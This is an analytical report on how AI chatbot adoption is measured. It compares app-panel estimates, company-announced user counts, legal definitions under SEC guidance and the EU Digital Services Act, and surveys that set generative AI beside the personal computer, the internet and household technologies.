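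Counting the people who remain requires an experiment, and search companies run experiments constantly. Hwang and colleagues compared two measures of success across about 4,000 experiments at Microsoft but kept the raw counts confidential. Baidu published percentage changes without the underlying totals. Some of Google's internal experiments became public only through an antitrust case, including tests suggesting that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Pichai's claim about extra queries presumably rests on a comparison with people or searches that had no overviews, so Google probably has much of the data needed to estimate what happens without them. It is not publicly known whether Google has ever told people that the overviews were gone and counted how many wanted them back.

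## App-panel estimates and legally defined user counts

Journalists and investors can use measurement firms' estimates, or figures that companies publish under legal rules, instead of the counts that companies choose to announce.

### From a sample of phones to a count of users

A panel estimate starts with devices that a firm can observe. Sensor Tower collects usage data from millions of devices through free apps that it publishes, according to its *Responsibly Sourced Data*. Similarweb also collects data through its own consumer products, and adds data from partners such as internet providers, from public web pages, and from millions of websites and apps that share their visitor statistics. Apptopia gets real download and revenue figures from more than 225,000 apps and uses them to model every other app in more than 50 countries.

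The firm then has to estimate the whole population's use from its sample. Suppose a country has 100 million phone owners, half of them under 35, and the panel has 8,000 phones belonging to people under 35 and 2,000 belonging to older people. In one month, 40% of the younger group and 10% of the older group use a chatbot. That is 34% of the panel, which would imply 34 million users nationwide. Weighting each age group by its real size lowers the estimate to 25 million. The firm can then calibrate its method against apps whose true audiences it knows. If its estimates for those apps are 25% too high, it lowers the chatbot estimate to 20 million.

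With 10,000 phones, the 34% estimate would have a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, and real panels are much larger. Bias matters more because adding phones wouldn't reduce it. Weighting by age assumes that young people on the panel use chatbots as much as other young people do, and calibration assumes that a chatbot behaves like the apps used for calibration.

Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) doubts that the panel resembles the public. At the time, the panel's data came from apps that included screen-time trackers, one of them advertised to people who want to "break their phone addiction", and a free ad blocker that could see all of a phone's internet traffic. This is a weakness, but it is unclear which way it skews the estimates, because people who install a screen-time tracker may use more apps than average or may be succeeding in using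 fewer.

Each month Apptopia compares its models' estimates with real data that it kept out of the models, though only for downloads and revenue, not active users, and only for apps that chose to share their data. Daring Fireball's further claim that app estimates, unlike political polls, are never tested against anything like an election result is therefore a little too strong.

Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* compared Similarweb's web estimates with eight websites' own records over 15 months. Graphite is a marketing agency and discloses a financial interest in AI looking large. The monthly ups and downs mostly matched, with a median worldwide correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, but the lowest was 0.47. Correlation also ignores the level, so an estimate that was always half the true number would score 1. Similarweb expects its estimates to follow the same trend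 as a site's own data, not to equal it. Graphite had no app records to test, and a headline about a billion app users depends on an estimated level of app use, which is the kind of number with the least outside checking.

Calibration has also led to abuse. App Annie, one of the largest sellers of app estimates, promised companies that it would aggregate and anonymize their confidential data before putting it into a model. According to the SEC (2021), the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it instead used the raw data from late 2014 to mid-2018 to alter the model's results and make them more valuable to trading firms. App Annie and its co-founder paid more than $10 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The altered estimates were probably more accurate than honest ones would have been, so a customer who checked them against real results would have been reassured.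 (Sensor Tower bought the company, by then renamed data.ai, in 2024.)

### Two figures for Gemini

Sensor Tower's market share estimates for May 2026 put ChatGPT well ahead of its rivals (*ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time*, 2026).

| Product | Sensor Tower's monthly users | Share of AI assistants | The company's own monthly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% | None |
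| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% | More than 900 million |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% | None |

Google's figure for Gemini is at least 238 million higher than Sensor Tower's. Timing can't explain much of the gap, because Google's count rose by only 50 million between May and late July, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next* (2026).

Missing iPhone users can't account for most of the gap either. Sensor Tower has had more trouble observing iPhones than Android phones, since Apple restricts what one app can learn about another. But when Gemini reached a billion users in August, only a little over 100 million of them were on Apple's mobile devices. Even if the panel had missed all of them, more than half of the gap would remain.

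A larger part of the gap may come from how people reach Gemini on Android. The assistant button can open Gemini over whatever is on the screen, and a panel app that records which app is in use could miss this or credit it to another Google app. Google's servers would receive the request either way. Google didn't define an active user when it announced the 900 million, so the figure might also include uses that most people wouldn't call opening the Gemini app. Both figures could then be right, with Google's closer to a count of everyone who reached Gemini and Sensor Tower's closer to a count of the standalone app's users.

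Google's and Sensor Tower's figures could also differ in how they handle people with several accounts or devices, whom Google might count more than once. Sensor Tower tries to count a person who uses both the website and the app only once in its combined audiences, which it calls True Audience. If it merges too many separate people, its total will be too low. The firm's app-only totals can be too high, because they may count someone with both an Apple and an Android device twice. The documentation for *sensortowerR 2.0*, a third-party program for retrieving Sensor Tower's data, warns that sums across Apple and Android devices "are not deduplicated people".

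Panels also cover some countries poorly. Sensor Tower's web data cover a little over 56 countries. Similarweb's *App Intelligence Country Coverage* lists 57 countries with app data, but not Nigeria, Bangladesh or Kenya. It describes the worldwide total as a separate estimate, not a sum of the countries. Any worldwide figure therefore involves some extrapolation. Gemini comes with many Android phones, which are especially common in poorer countries, so a model based on habits in richer countries could easily undercount Gemini's users. Panels probably also miss many computers that employers and schools manage, because people can't freely install software on them.

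ChatGPT's user counts can be used to check roughly whether Sensor Tower's estimates are low in general. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in February and a billion in August, so it probably had about 950 million in May. If Sensor Tower's estimate of 1.1 billion monthly users is right, about 86% of the people who used ChatGPT that month used it in any given week. That seems high, given how many people told the Reuters Institute that they used chatbots only monthly or had barely tried them. If Sensor Tower undercounted ChatGPT by the same proportion as it may have undercounted Gemini, ChatGPT had about 1.5 billion monthly users and the share was a little under two thirds, which is more plausible. But duplicates in OpenAI's count would also raise the percentage, so this is only mild evidence against the panel.

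ChatGPT is ahead of Gemini whichever figure is right. Its lead is about 20% using Google's count and about 65% using Sensor Tower's.

### Market shares

Market shares depend on how a firm calculates the total number of users. Dividing each of Sensor Tower's three user estimates by the product's market share gives about 2.4 billion every time. The firm has evidently added the products' audiences together, so a person who uses two assistants counts twice in the total. ChatGPT can therefore lose share without losing users. If it has 100 users and its rivals have 80 between them, its share is 56%. If 30 of its users also start using Gemini, its share drops to 48%.

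*ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports Apptopia's finding that one in five AI users uses several of the apps. On Apptopia's data, ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Counting the app and website together, Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's share did not fall below half until March 2026.

The firms disagree much more about Grok. Apptopia put its share at 15.2% in January 2026, while Sensor Tower put it at less than 5% in May. Adding web users to the total is unlikely to shrink a share that much, so either Grok lost most of its share in four months or the firms were measuring different things, perhaps in different countries. SpaceX's count of 117 million Grok users in March would be just under 5% of Sensor Tower's total, which supports Sensor Tower's figure, at least for monthly users worldwide.

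Graphite, using Similarweb's data, finds that ChatGPT had 89% of worldwide sessions across five AI products at the end of 2025. Session counts give more weight to people who open a product often, so a product with less than half of the users can still have most of the sessions.

### Web against app

ChatGPT started as a website and became mainly a phone app, so web data alone understate its growth. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew by about 50% between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Similarweb's web data leave out visits through apps, and people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025.

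A rough calculation gives the size of the shift. Graphite estimates that apps accounted for 83% of AI sessions worldwide, which leaves 17% for the web. If ChatGPT had the same split in November 2025, and each user was as active as a year earlier, total use would have risen from 100 units to 300, with 51 of the 300 on the web. Web use had grown to 1.5 times its level a year earlier, so it would have started at 34. App use would then have nearly quadrupled, from 66 to 249.

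Some of the difference may arise because ChatGPT's newer users visit less often than the early ones did, which would make visits grow more slowly than users even if nobody switched devices. The 83% is also probably too high, because Similarweb counts web visits and app sessions differently. A web visit continues until someone has been inactive for 30 minutes, but an app session lasts only while the person is using the app. Checking an answer four times in 20 minutes could count as one visit on the web but four sessions in the app.

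Claude shows the reverse pattern. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's app had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026 (Reuters, 2026), compared with 245 million across app and web in May. More than three quarters of Claude's estimated audience apparently used only the website. ChatGPT had about 18 times as many users as Claude in the app-only estimates and about 4.5 times as many in the combined ones.

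Similarweb estimated that the Claude app had 157 million users in August 2026. Most of the difference between that estimate and the 56 million figure for May is due to how fast Claude was growing. The News in Data gives Similarweb's estimate for a year earlier as 9 million. If the app grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it would have had about 77 million users in May, which is still well above 56 million.

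Mixing channels can also produce a false comparison. ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT* reports that Sensor Tower estimated ChatGPT's monthly users at about 810 million in November 2025. OpenAI had announced 800 million weekly users the month before, and very few products have almost as many weekly users as monthly users, so the 810 million probably covered only the app. Sensor Tower estimated that the app reached a billion users in May 2026, 62% more than a year earlier, and steady growth between those two points gives just under 790 million for November. Nolan compared the 810 million with Google's 750 million for Gemini and concluded that the gap was closing fast. The gap may have been closing fast, but if the 810 million covered only the app, it was larger than those figures suggested.

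The time a product takes to reach a user threshold also depends on which channel is measured. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) puts ChatGPT's time to a billion monthly app users at "just three years". That count starts with the release of the iPhone app in May 2023, six months after the website opened. By then, ChatGPT already had a large audience who only had to install the app.

### What American securities rules ask for

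Companies publicly traded in the United States have to explain their results in a section of their reports called management's discussion and analysis. SEC guidance printed in the Federal Register (2020) covers performance metrics in that section and gives daily and monthly active users as examples. The company should generally define the metric, describe how it calculates it, explain why it is useful to investors, and state how managers use it to run the business. If the metric relies on estimates or assumptions, the company should consider whether the metric would be misleading without disclosing them.

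The guidance also covers changes of method. A company that starts counting differently should consider explaining what changed, why, and how much it affected the figures, and may need to recalculate earlier ones. Such an explanation would have been useful in September 2026, when ChatGPT's announced audience jumped by 200 million. If OpenAI had given the number in a report covered by the guidance, and a new method had caused an important part of the jump, investors could have expected an explanation.

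But the SEC did not define an active user. A company could count everyone who opens an app for one second, as long as it explained this and the result wasn't misleading. Under the guidance, companies should consider whether they have effective internal controls over such figures, but they don't need an outside auditor to recount the users. The guidance also has little to do with most of the well-known AI totals. OpenAI announced its figures mainly at product events and in blog posts, Google gave the 900 million in a speech, and Zuckerberg announced Meta AI's billion at a shareholder meeting. Laws against deceiving investors can apply to such statements, but they don't require the speaker to define the figure.

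### Duplicate and fake accounts at Facebook

Meta's regulatory filings are among the most informative about the limits of user counts. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.60 billion daily active people for June 2026, an estimate of individuals across its four main apps. Until 2024 it also published daily and monthly user figures for Facebook alone. These figures counted accounts, and Meta separately estimated how many weren't distinct, genuine people.

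In mid-2012, Facebook estimated that 8.7% of its 955 million monthly users, or about 83 million, were duplicate accounts (4.8%), accounts in the wrong category, such as a personal profile for a pet (2.4%), or accounts meant for spam or other abuse (1.5%). If the same percentage applied that September, when Facebook reached a billion monthly users, those users represented about 913 million people. Facebook would then have reached a billion people roughly five months later, in early 2013, after about 108 months instead of 103.

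That corrected figure isn't comparable with ChatGPT's 44 months, which hasn't been corrected for duplicates. OpenAI has acknowledged duplicates but hasn't estimated how many there are.

In 2017 Facebook raised its estimate of duplicate accounts from 6% of monthly users to 10%, and attributed the increase mainly to better data and methods rather than a surge in duplicates. By the end of 2020 it estimated that 11% were duplicates and 5% were false accounts. Its error estimates for 2012 may therefore have been too low, even if they were made carefully.

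When a company counts people instead of accounts, its headline number includes a correction for duplicate accounts. This is closer to what readers expect a user count to measure, but the total depends on a model that outsiders can't inspect. It can also still include fake users. Facebook estimated that at the end of 2020, about 3% of the monthly active people it counted across its apps consisted only of accounts that broke its rules, such as bots.

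### Twitter's monetizable users

In early 2019 Twitter announced that it would replace monthly users with "monetizable daily active users", meaning people, organizations or other accounts that logged in on a given day through Twitter's website or an app able to show ads. It later added users of its paid products. For the last quarter of 2018 it had 321 million monthly users and 126 million monetizable daily ones. The change had a clear business purpose, since Twitter sold advertising and couldn't show ads to everyone it had been counting. The new measure was also rising while the monthly count was falling.

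Twitter overcounted its users despite having a precise definition of an active user. In March 2019 it began letting people link several accounts. When someone took an action on their main account, Twitter counted all the linked accounts as active. The company disclosed the error in April 2022 and cut its figure for the last quarter of 2021 from 216.6 million to 214.7 million.

The correction was less than 1%, so it hardly changed anyone's view of Twitter's size. But the error had lasted three years, even though Twitter had published its definition and was required to maintain controls over its disclosures. Twitter also had no corrected data for the period before late 2020. A similar error in an AI company's count could last just as long, and a company with no duty to correct the record might never disclose it.

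Musk later tried to abandon the purchase, in part by disputing Twitter's estimate that false or spam accounts were fewer than 5% of its monetizable users. Twitter had defined which accounts counted as monetizable users, but its estimate still depended on people reviewing a sample of accounts and judging which were fake.

### Active recipients in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a common legal definition of a user. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly "active recipients" in the EU at least every six months. Services with 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population, can face stricter duties, including annual risk assessments and outside audits.

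An active recipient of a platform is someone who asks it to host information or is exposed to information that it hosts and spreads. Reading or watching is enough, even without an account. An active recipient of a search engine must submit a query and see the results. Under the law's explanatory text, companies should avoid counting the same person twice across websites and apps where possible, and may leave out bots. The text also excludes incidental use through another service, such as seeing a snippet of a platform's content in search results.

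The legal definition fixes the period, the territory and the minimum action, which companies otherwise choose themselves. The company still has to decide how to recognize the same person on two devices, because the law doesn't require it to track individuals. It may also be able to argue about where a service begins and ends. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the outside sellers' business made it a platform under the EU's Digital Services Act. It had more than 83 million active users but argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the outside sellers' share of its sales. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the European Commission and accepted the larger number, because Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen only its own goods.

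OpenAI has published its EU count for ChatGPT search, the function that looks things up on the web, and not for ChatGPT as a whole:

| Six months ending | Average monthly active recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |

The latest of these is more than two and a half times the threshold. It leaves out Europeans who used ChatGPT but whose questions never led to a web search. The elevenfold growth is also much faster than ChatGPT's own growth in that period. OpenAI launched the search function for paying users at the end of October 2024 and opened it to everyone the following February, so much of the increase came from existing users gaining access.

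Companies usually benefit from announcing a large audience, but under the Digital Services Act a large audience brings extra legal obligations. A company near the threshold has a reason to count narrowly, which makes the EU figures a useful check on totals meant for investors and advertisers. The figures are less useful for separating deliberate from incidental use, because ChatGPT can search the web automatically while answering a question, and a person who never asked for a search can then count as an active recipient of its search service.

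## Surveys of people, and comparisons with the computer and the internet

Surveys count people, so someone with two phones and three accounts counts once. They also let researchers compare AI with older technologies, by asking almost the same question about AI that the US government asked Americans about computer use in 1984. But a survey only captures use that people remember, recognize as AI and choose to report, and small changes in a question can change the result by several percentage points.

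### The Real-Time Population Survey

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, describe their study as the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use at work and at home. They added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. That survey copies the questions and timing of the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, so they can check their sample against its much larger one.

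*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that about 5,000 people answer each quarter. They come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people run by the survey company Qualtrics, and each earns roughly $2 for finishing. The panel isn't a random sample of Americans, so Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population by age, sex, education, income and other characteristics, and the researchers weight the answers to correct any remaining mismatch.

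Weighting can't correct for every bias. People who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. Bick and colleagues put their questions to a second online panel in December 2024 and got almost the same result (41% used generative AI, against 40% in their own survey), but both panels could share this bias. Pew Research Center's survey is a better check because it drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Later that year, 29% of respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey said they used it. ChatGPT grew in between, so Pew would presumably have found more users if it had asked later. The comparison gives no sign that the online panel's figure is too high.

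The survey defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. It asks employed people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and, separately, whether they use it outside their job. Anyone who says yes to either question counts as a user. The questions don't specify a period, so people decide for themselves whether occasional use is enough to say yes.

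Question order mattered a lot. Until August 2025, Bick and colleagues first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. That month they randomly gave some people the old order and asked others directly whether they used it. With the old order, 79.6% had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% of those asked directly, who also reported higher use. They suspect that some people said no because they guessed it would shorten the survey. To compensate, they raised their 2024 results by five to six percentage points, which took adoption in late 2024 from about 40% to 45%.

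This correction assumes that the old order hid as many users in 2024 as in 2025. That seems reasonable, because the share who said they had heard of generative AI under the old order barely changed between the two years. The corrected figures appear in two data series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and its counterpart for employed people, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*:

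| Survey | Adults 18 to 64 who use generative AI | Employed adults who use it for work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

Bick and colleagues first reported the August 2025 figure as 54.6%. The dip in work use in late 2024 may be mostly chance, because with roughly 3,500 employed respondents, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points either way.

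### Comparing AI with the computer

Bick and colleagues compare technologies from different decades by the number of years since each one's first mass-market product. They count from August 1981 for the computer, when IBM released its personal computer, and from November 2022 for AI, when ChatGPT was released. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The government first asked about computers in October 1984, in a supplement to the Current Population Survey. It asked employed people, "Do you [directly] use a computer for your job?", and included a second question about use at home.

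| | Computers, 1984 | Generative AI, late 2024, as first reported | Generative AI, late 2024, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since launch | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Use for work | 25% | 27% | About 32% |
| Use outside work | 5% | 34% | About 38% |

AI's lead over the computer in adoption was much larger outside work than at work, probably because of cost. Employers paid for office computers, but families had to buy their own, which was expensive. ChatGPT offers free accounts, which people can use at work or at home.

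Cost also affects how to interpret the workplace figures. A firm that bought computers in 1984 had to expect benefits worth thousands of dollars, while an employee who opens a free chatbot only has to hope to save a few minutes. Bick and colleagues therefore warn that similar adoption at work doesn't imply similar benefits. If anything, 25% of workers using computers in 1984 is stronger evidence that people found the technology useful than 27% using AI in 2024.

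Bick and colleagues wrote in their working paper that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the personal computer, and they kept that wording in October 2025, after they had corrected the numbers. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, says "faster than". The newer wording fits the corrected data better, because about 32% of workers used AI after two years, while 25% used computers after three.

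Later surveys allow a comparison at the same length of time after launch. IBM's computer had been on sale for 38 months in October 1984, and ChatGPT had been available for 38 months at the end of January 2026. Even at work, the two technologies' adoption rates are no longer close. In February 2026, 43% of workers used generative AI, compared with 25% who used computers in 1984.

The gap would be wider if the computer's starting date were moved back to 1977, when three popular computers, including the Apple II, came out. The 1984 figure would then be a seventh-year result instead of a third-year one. The government's question also favors the computer because it was about "a computer", not a personal computer. A clerk at a terminal connected to a company mainframe could say yes, although mainframes had been in offices long before 1981. The home question favors AI, because it missed people who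 used a computer at a school or library, while the AI question counts use anywhere outside a job.

The early users of computers and AI were similar in most respects. In both cases, workers with a university degree were about twice as likely to use the technology as those without one, and workers under 50 were more likely to use it than older workers. But computer use was 6 percentage points higher among women in 1984, because so many worked as secretaries, while AI use was 7.5 points higher among men in 2024. Computer use also varied more by occupation. More than half of workers in three broad occupational groups used computers and fewer than a tenth did in two others, whereas AI use in every group was between 15% and 50%.

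### Comparing AI with the internet

Bick and colleagues measure internet adoption from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. The government didn't ask about internet use in a comparable way until 2001, so they use estimates from the International Telecommunication Union for the first six years. About 20% of Americans were online in the second year and 60% in the seventh. Generative AI was at about 45% after less than two years and 62% after three and a half, so it took roughly half as long as the internet to reach 60%.

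That comparison slightly favors AI. The early internet estimates cover people of all ages, while the AI survey leaves out everyone over 64, who were slower to adopt both technologies. Going online also required a computer, a modem and a subscription.

An earlier starting date for AI would narrow the gap. Epoch AI considers counting from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. That would add about two years, so AI would have taken about five and a half years to reach 62%, still slightly faster than the internet. Epoch AI prefers ChatGPT's release, which matches the other dates better. GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers, and if early versions for specialists count, the internet's start date should also be well before 1995.

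Comparing one age group avoids some of these problems. In a late 2025 poll by Epoch AI and the polling firm Blue Rose Research, about 34% of Americans aged 65 and over said they had used an AI service in the past week. Internet use in that age group was at about the same level in 2007. Counting from the internet's 1995 starting date, older Americans took about 12 years to reach that level, compared with three years for AI. Many of them were already online when ChatGPT came out, so they faced far fewer barriers to using AI.

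### Electricity, telephones and other household goods

In July 2025 Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with a longer list of technologies, using a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the share of US households that had each technology on the list. Electricity took about four decades to go from almost no households to 70%, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI fitted a line to the time past technologies took to reach each level of adoption, then extended it to 2022 to predict how long a product launched that year would take.

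| Share reached | Prediction from the trend | ChatGPT, weekly use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 years | Just under 2 years |
| 30% | About 10.5 years | About 2.5 years |
| 50% | About 12 years | Not reached by July 2025 |
| 70% | About 13 years | Not reached by July 2025 |

The trend has limited predictive value, especially for the first 10% of households. The time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years for technologies of 1900 to 17 for those of 2000, but the time to reach 10% didn't fall. The prediction of 8 years is therefore close to the average for earlier technologies. Epoch AI also included only technologies that had reached 70% in the data. Because the data ended in 2005, this excluded the internet, the closest comparison to ChatGPT.

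The ChatGPT figures in the table are also estimates. OpenAI hadn't given a weekly count for the United States, so Epoch AI multiplied the worldwide count by the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website. It put that share at 15.7% for a daily estimate in March 2025. At the same share, 10% of the US population corresponds to about 217 million weekly users worldwide, which fits OpenAI's announcements of 200 million in August 2024 and 300 million that December. But 30% would require about 650 million, and Epoch AI puts the worldwide total in April 2025 at 500 million, which implies only 23% of Americans. ChatGPT probably reached 30% some months later than Epoch AI says, unless the American share was higher that spring. An error of some months would be small compared with a prediction of ten and a half years.

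A bigger difference is that the ChatGPT figures count individuals and the older ones count households. A household has a telephone if anyone in it does, so a technology can reach 10% of households well before 10% of people have their own. The average American household has about 2.5 people. If ChatGPT users were scattered at random, 10% of people using it would put at least one user in about 23% of households, and it would have reached 10% of households when only 4% of people used it. Users cluster in families, so the gap is smaller, but counting households would still make ChatGPT's adoption look faster. On the other hand, a single telephone served the whole household, while one person's use of a chatbot may not benefit the others.

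"Having" a product also means different things for microwaves and ChatGPT. A family that bought a microwave counted as an owner even if it rarely used it, while ChatGPT's users counted only if they came back within a week. The ChatGPT count is therefore stricter, although buying a microwave shows more commitment than typing a free question. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite like for like but argues that its conclusion stands. It almost certainly does, because the gap at 10% adoption is about six years. That conclusion is about how fast people adopted each product and doesn't show how much they wanted it.

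### Polls and company counts

In Epoch AI's late 2025 poll, about 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. Far fewer had used Meta AI than either.

The ChatGPT result roughly agrees with OpenAI's count. If the poll result holds for all 270 million or so American adults, about 95 million used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had announced 800 million weekly users worldwide, and 15.7% of that, the American share in March, is 126 million. Teenagers and duplicate accounts explain some of the difference. The American share had probably also fallen since March, because use was growing faster in countries such as India.

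Gemini's result is plausible too. In the poll, Gemini had about 70% as many weekly users as ChatGPT. Google's count of 650 million monthly users was 81% of OpenAI's weekly count, and Gemini's weekly count would have been lower than its monthly count.

Polls and company counts differ most for Meta AI. Meta reported more than a billion monthly users, but in Pew's February 2026 survey only 14% of American adults, or about 38 million people, said they used it. The other roughly 960 million would have to come from abroad, where they would make up about 30% of the people who use Meta's apps each day. That is twice the American rate, but it is conceivable because WhatsApp is much more popular in many other countries. Meta would also count any Americans who used Meta AI without knowing its name, or who tapped it by accident and forgot, and a poll would probably miss them.

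Polls also disagree with each other, even when the same firm runs them. In Epoch AI's results, 60% of men and 54% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. But when Blue Rose Research asked Americans in November 2025 how often they used AI tools, only 39% answered "once or twice a week" or more. Some difference is expected, because a person who uses AI once a month will sometimes have used it in the past week. The rest may come from memory, since people can remember more uses when asked about specific products than when asked a general question. On the general question, the share reporting at least weekly use had risen only about two percentage points since the summer, which Epoch AI calls essentially flat.

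Results for May 2026 show a similar conflict. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used an AI platform in the past week. In the Real-Time Population Survey that month, 62% of adults under 65 used generative AI at all. The SSRS figure should be lower, because it covers only one week's use and includes older people. SSRS, a polling company, draws on a panel recruited by random sampling, so a weaker sample probably doesn't explain the difference. SSRS reports results for seven named platforms, including Copilot and Meta AI, and people who answer about each of these may count using features that they wouldn't otherwise describe as generative AI.

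The growth rates differ even more. SSRS estimates that weekly users rose by 25% in three months, from 139.9 million to 175.5 million, while adoption in the Real-Time Population Survey rose by 7% over the same period. Existing users returning more often could explain part of SSRS's increase, but a rise that steep deserves some suspicion until later surveys repeat it.

### AI that people don't notice

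Company logs can count people who never meant to use an AI feature, while surveys can miss people who use AI without noticing it or without thinking of it as AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a regularly updated page that compares surveys, warns that self-reports may miss AI embedded in other products, including spell-checkers and autocomplete.

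Surveys could miss many people who see AI summaries. In Pew's browsing records, more than half of the panel came across one in a single month. When Agarwal and Sen hid the summaries, hardly any of their participants were sure that anything had changed. Someone who can't tell whether the summaries are there is unlikely to mention them in a survey.

The Real-Time Population Survey's design makes such omissions likely. Its definition refers to AI that responds to prompts, and a person looking up a train time probably doesn't think of the search as a prompt. The survey also asks about AI inside existing software, such as Microsoft Copilot, and about 16% of respondents reported using it in late 2024. But it asks this only of people who have already said they use generative AI. Someone whose only contact with AI is a summary or a writing suggestion will probably answer no at the start and never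 see the list of products.

Leaving such people out mostly helps a survey measure deliberate use, because they didn't set out to use AI. But the survey will also miss people who use WhatsApp's assistant on purpose and think of it simply as part of WhatsApp.

What people consider AI can also change over time. Epoch AI was surprised that in Pew surveys, the reported frequency of interacting with AI barely changed between 2022 and 2024. By contrast, Gallup found that the share of workers using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in 2025. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so most people who told Pew that year that they often interacted with AI must have meant something else, such as voice assistants or recommendations. Chatbot use could have grown quickly without changing the answers to such a broad question.

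### Is use at work rising or falling?

Surveys of workers differ on both the level of AI use and whether it is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's comparison shows use at work rising toward 50% in Gallup's surveys and in those of Bick and colleagues, but falling in a third survey. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports the third survey, which covered about 25,000 people in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. In that survey, about 30% of workers used generative AI in early 2025 and between 35% and 40% later that year, with a decline toward the end.

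Hartley and colleagues copied several of Bick and colleagues' questions word for word, so wording can't explain much of the disagreement. Hartley and colleagues' survey also includes workers over 65, which would slightly lower the level of use but wouldn't make it fall over time. It still begins by asking whether people have heard of generative AI, the question that lowered Bick and colleagues' early results, but that too could explain a lower level more easily than a decline.

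Hartley and colleagues support their finding of a decline by noting that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" were also falling. This is weak evidence, because people who have the app on their phone don't need to search for its name. Each round of their survey had about 4,200 respondents, so a change of two or three points could be due to chance. Since the other two surveys show growth, use at work was more likely rising than falling.

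Gallup's surveys are larger but define use more loosely. In February 2026 Gallup asked 23,717 employees how often they used AI in their role. Half used it at some point in the year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Bick and colleagues' figure for the same month, 43%, falls between the two, which makes sense if many people who use AI a few times a year don't consider themselves users. Headlines about the same survey series can also conflict. Gallup's previous survey had found no growth in the total number of users, and TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?* reported that 49% of workers never used AI in their role, while Tom's Hardware described a "landmark threshold" three months later.

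### Asking firms instead of workers

Surveys of businesses produce an even wider range. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's survey of businesses | Firms, each counted once | 18% use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | 41% use generative AI for work |
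| Atlanta Fed's survey of executives | Firms, weighted by number of employees | 54% use language models, 78% use some form of AI |

The Census Bureau's figure rose from about 10% in September 2025 to 18% at the end of the year, probably mostly because the bureau changed its question. Until November, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI "in any of its business functions". Adoption under the old question had been growing by about 4 points a year, so real growth probably accounts for only a point or so of the increase.

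After the question changed, reported use more than doubled in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, but rose by less than half in professional services, which includes law and accounting, from about 23% to 33%. A furniture maker that used ChatGPT to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question, because the AI didn't help make furniture. Writing documents is a large part of the service a law firm sells, so the old question already captured more of its AI use.

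Allen thinks most of the remaining disagreement comes from which firms the surveys reach and how they count them. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, and large firms use AI more, so the share of firms that use AI is lower than the share of workers employed at such firms. The executives' figure of 78% is the share of workers whose firm uses AI, including those who don't use it themselves.

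Firm size can't easily explain the whole gap between 18% and 78%, though. When the Atlanta Fed counted each firm in its sample once, the figure was still 69%. About 38% of those firms had fewer than 50 employees. If these small firms used AI at the Census rate of 18%, every larger firm would have to use it for the total to reach 69%. The executives probably also had a broader idea of AI in mind, because they chose from a list of seven technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. A factory that used robots but no chatbots could count as an AI user.

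## ChatGPT prompts compared with Google searches

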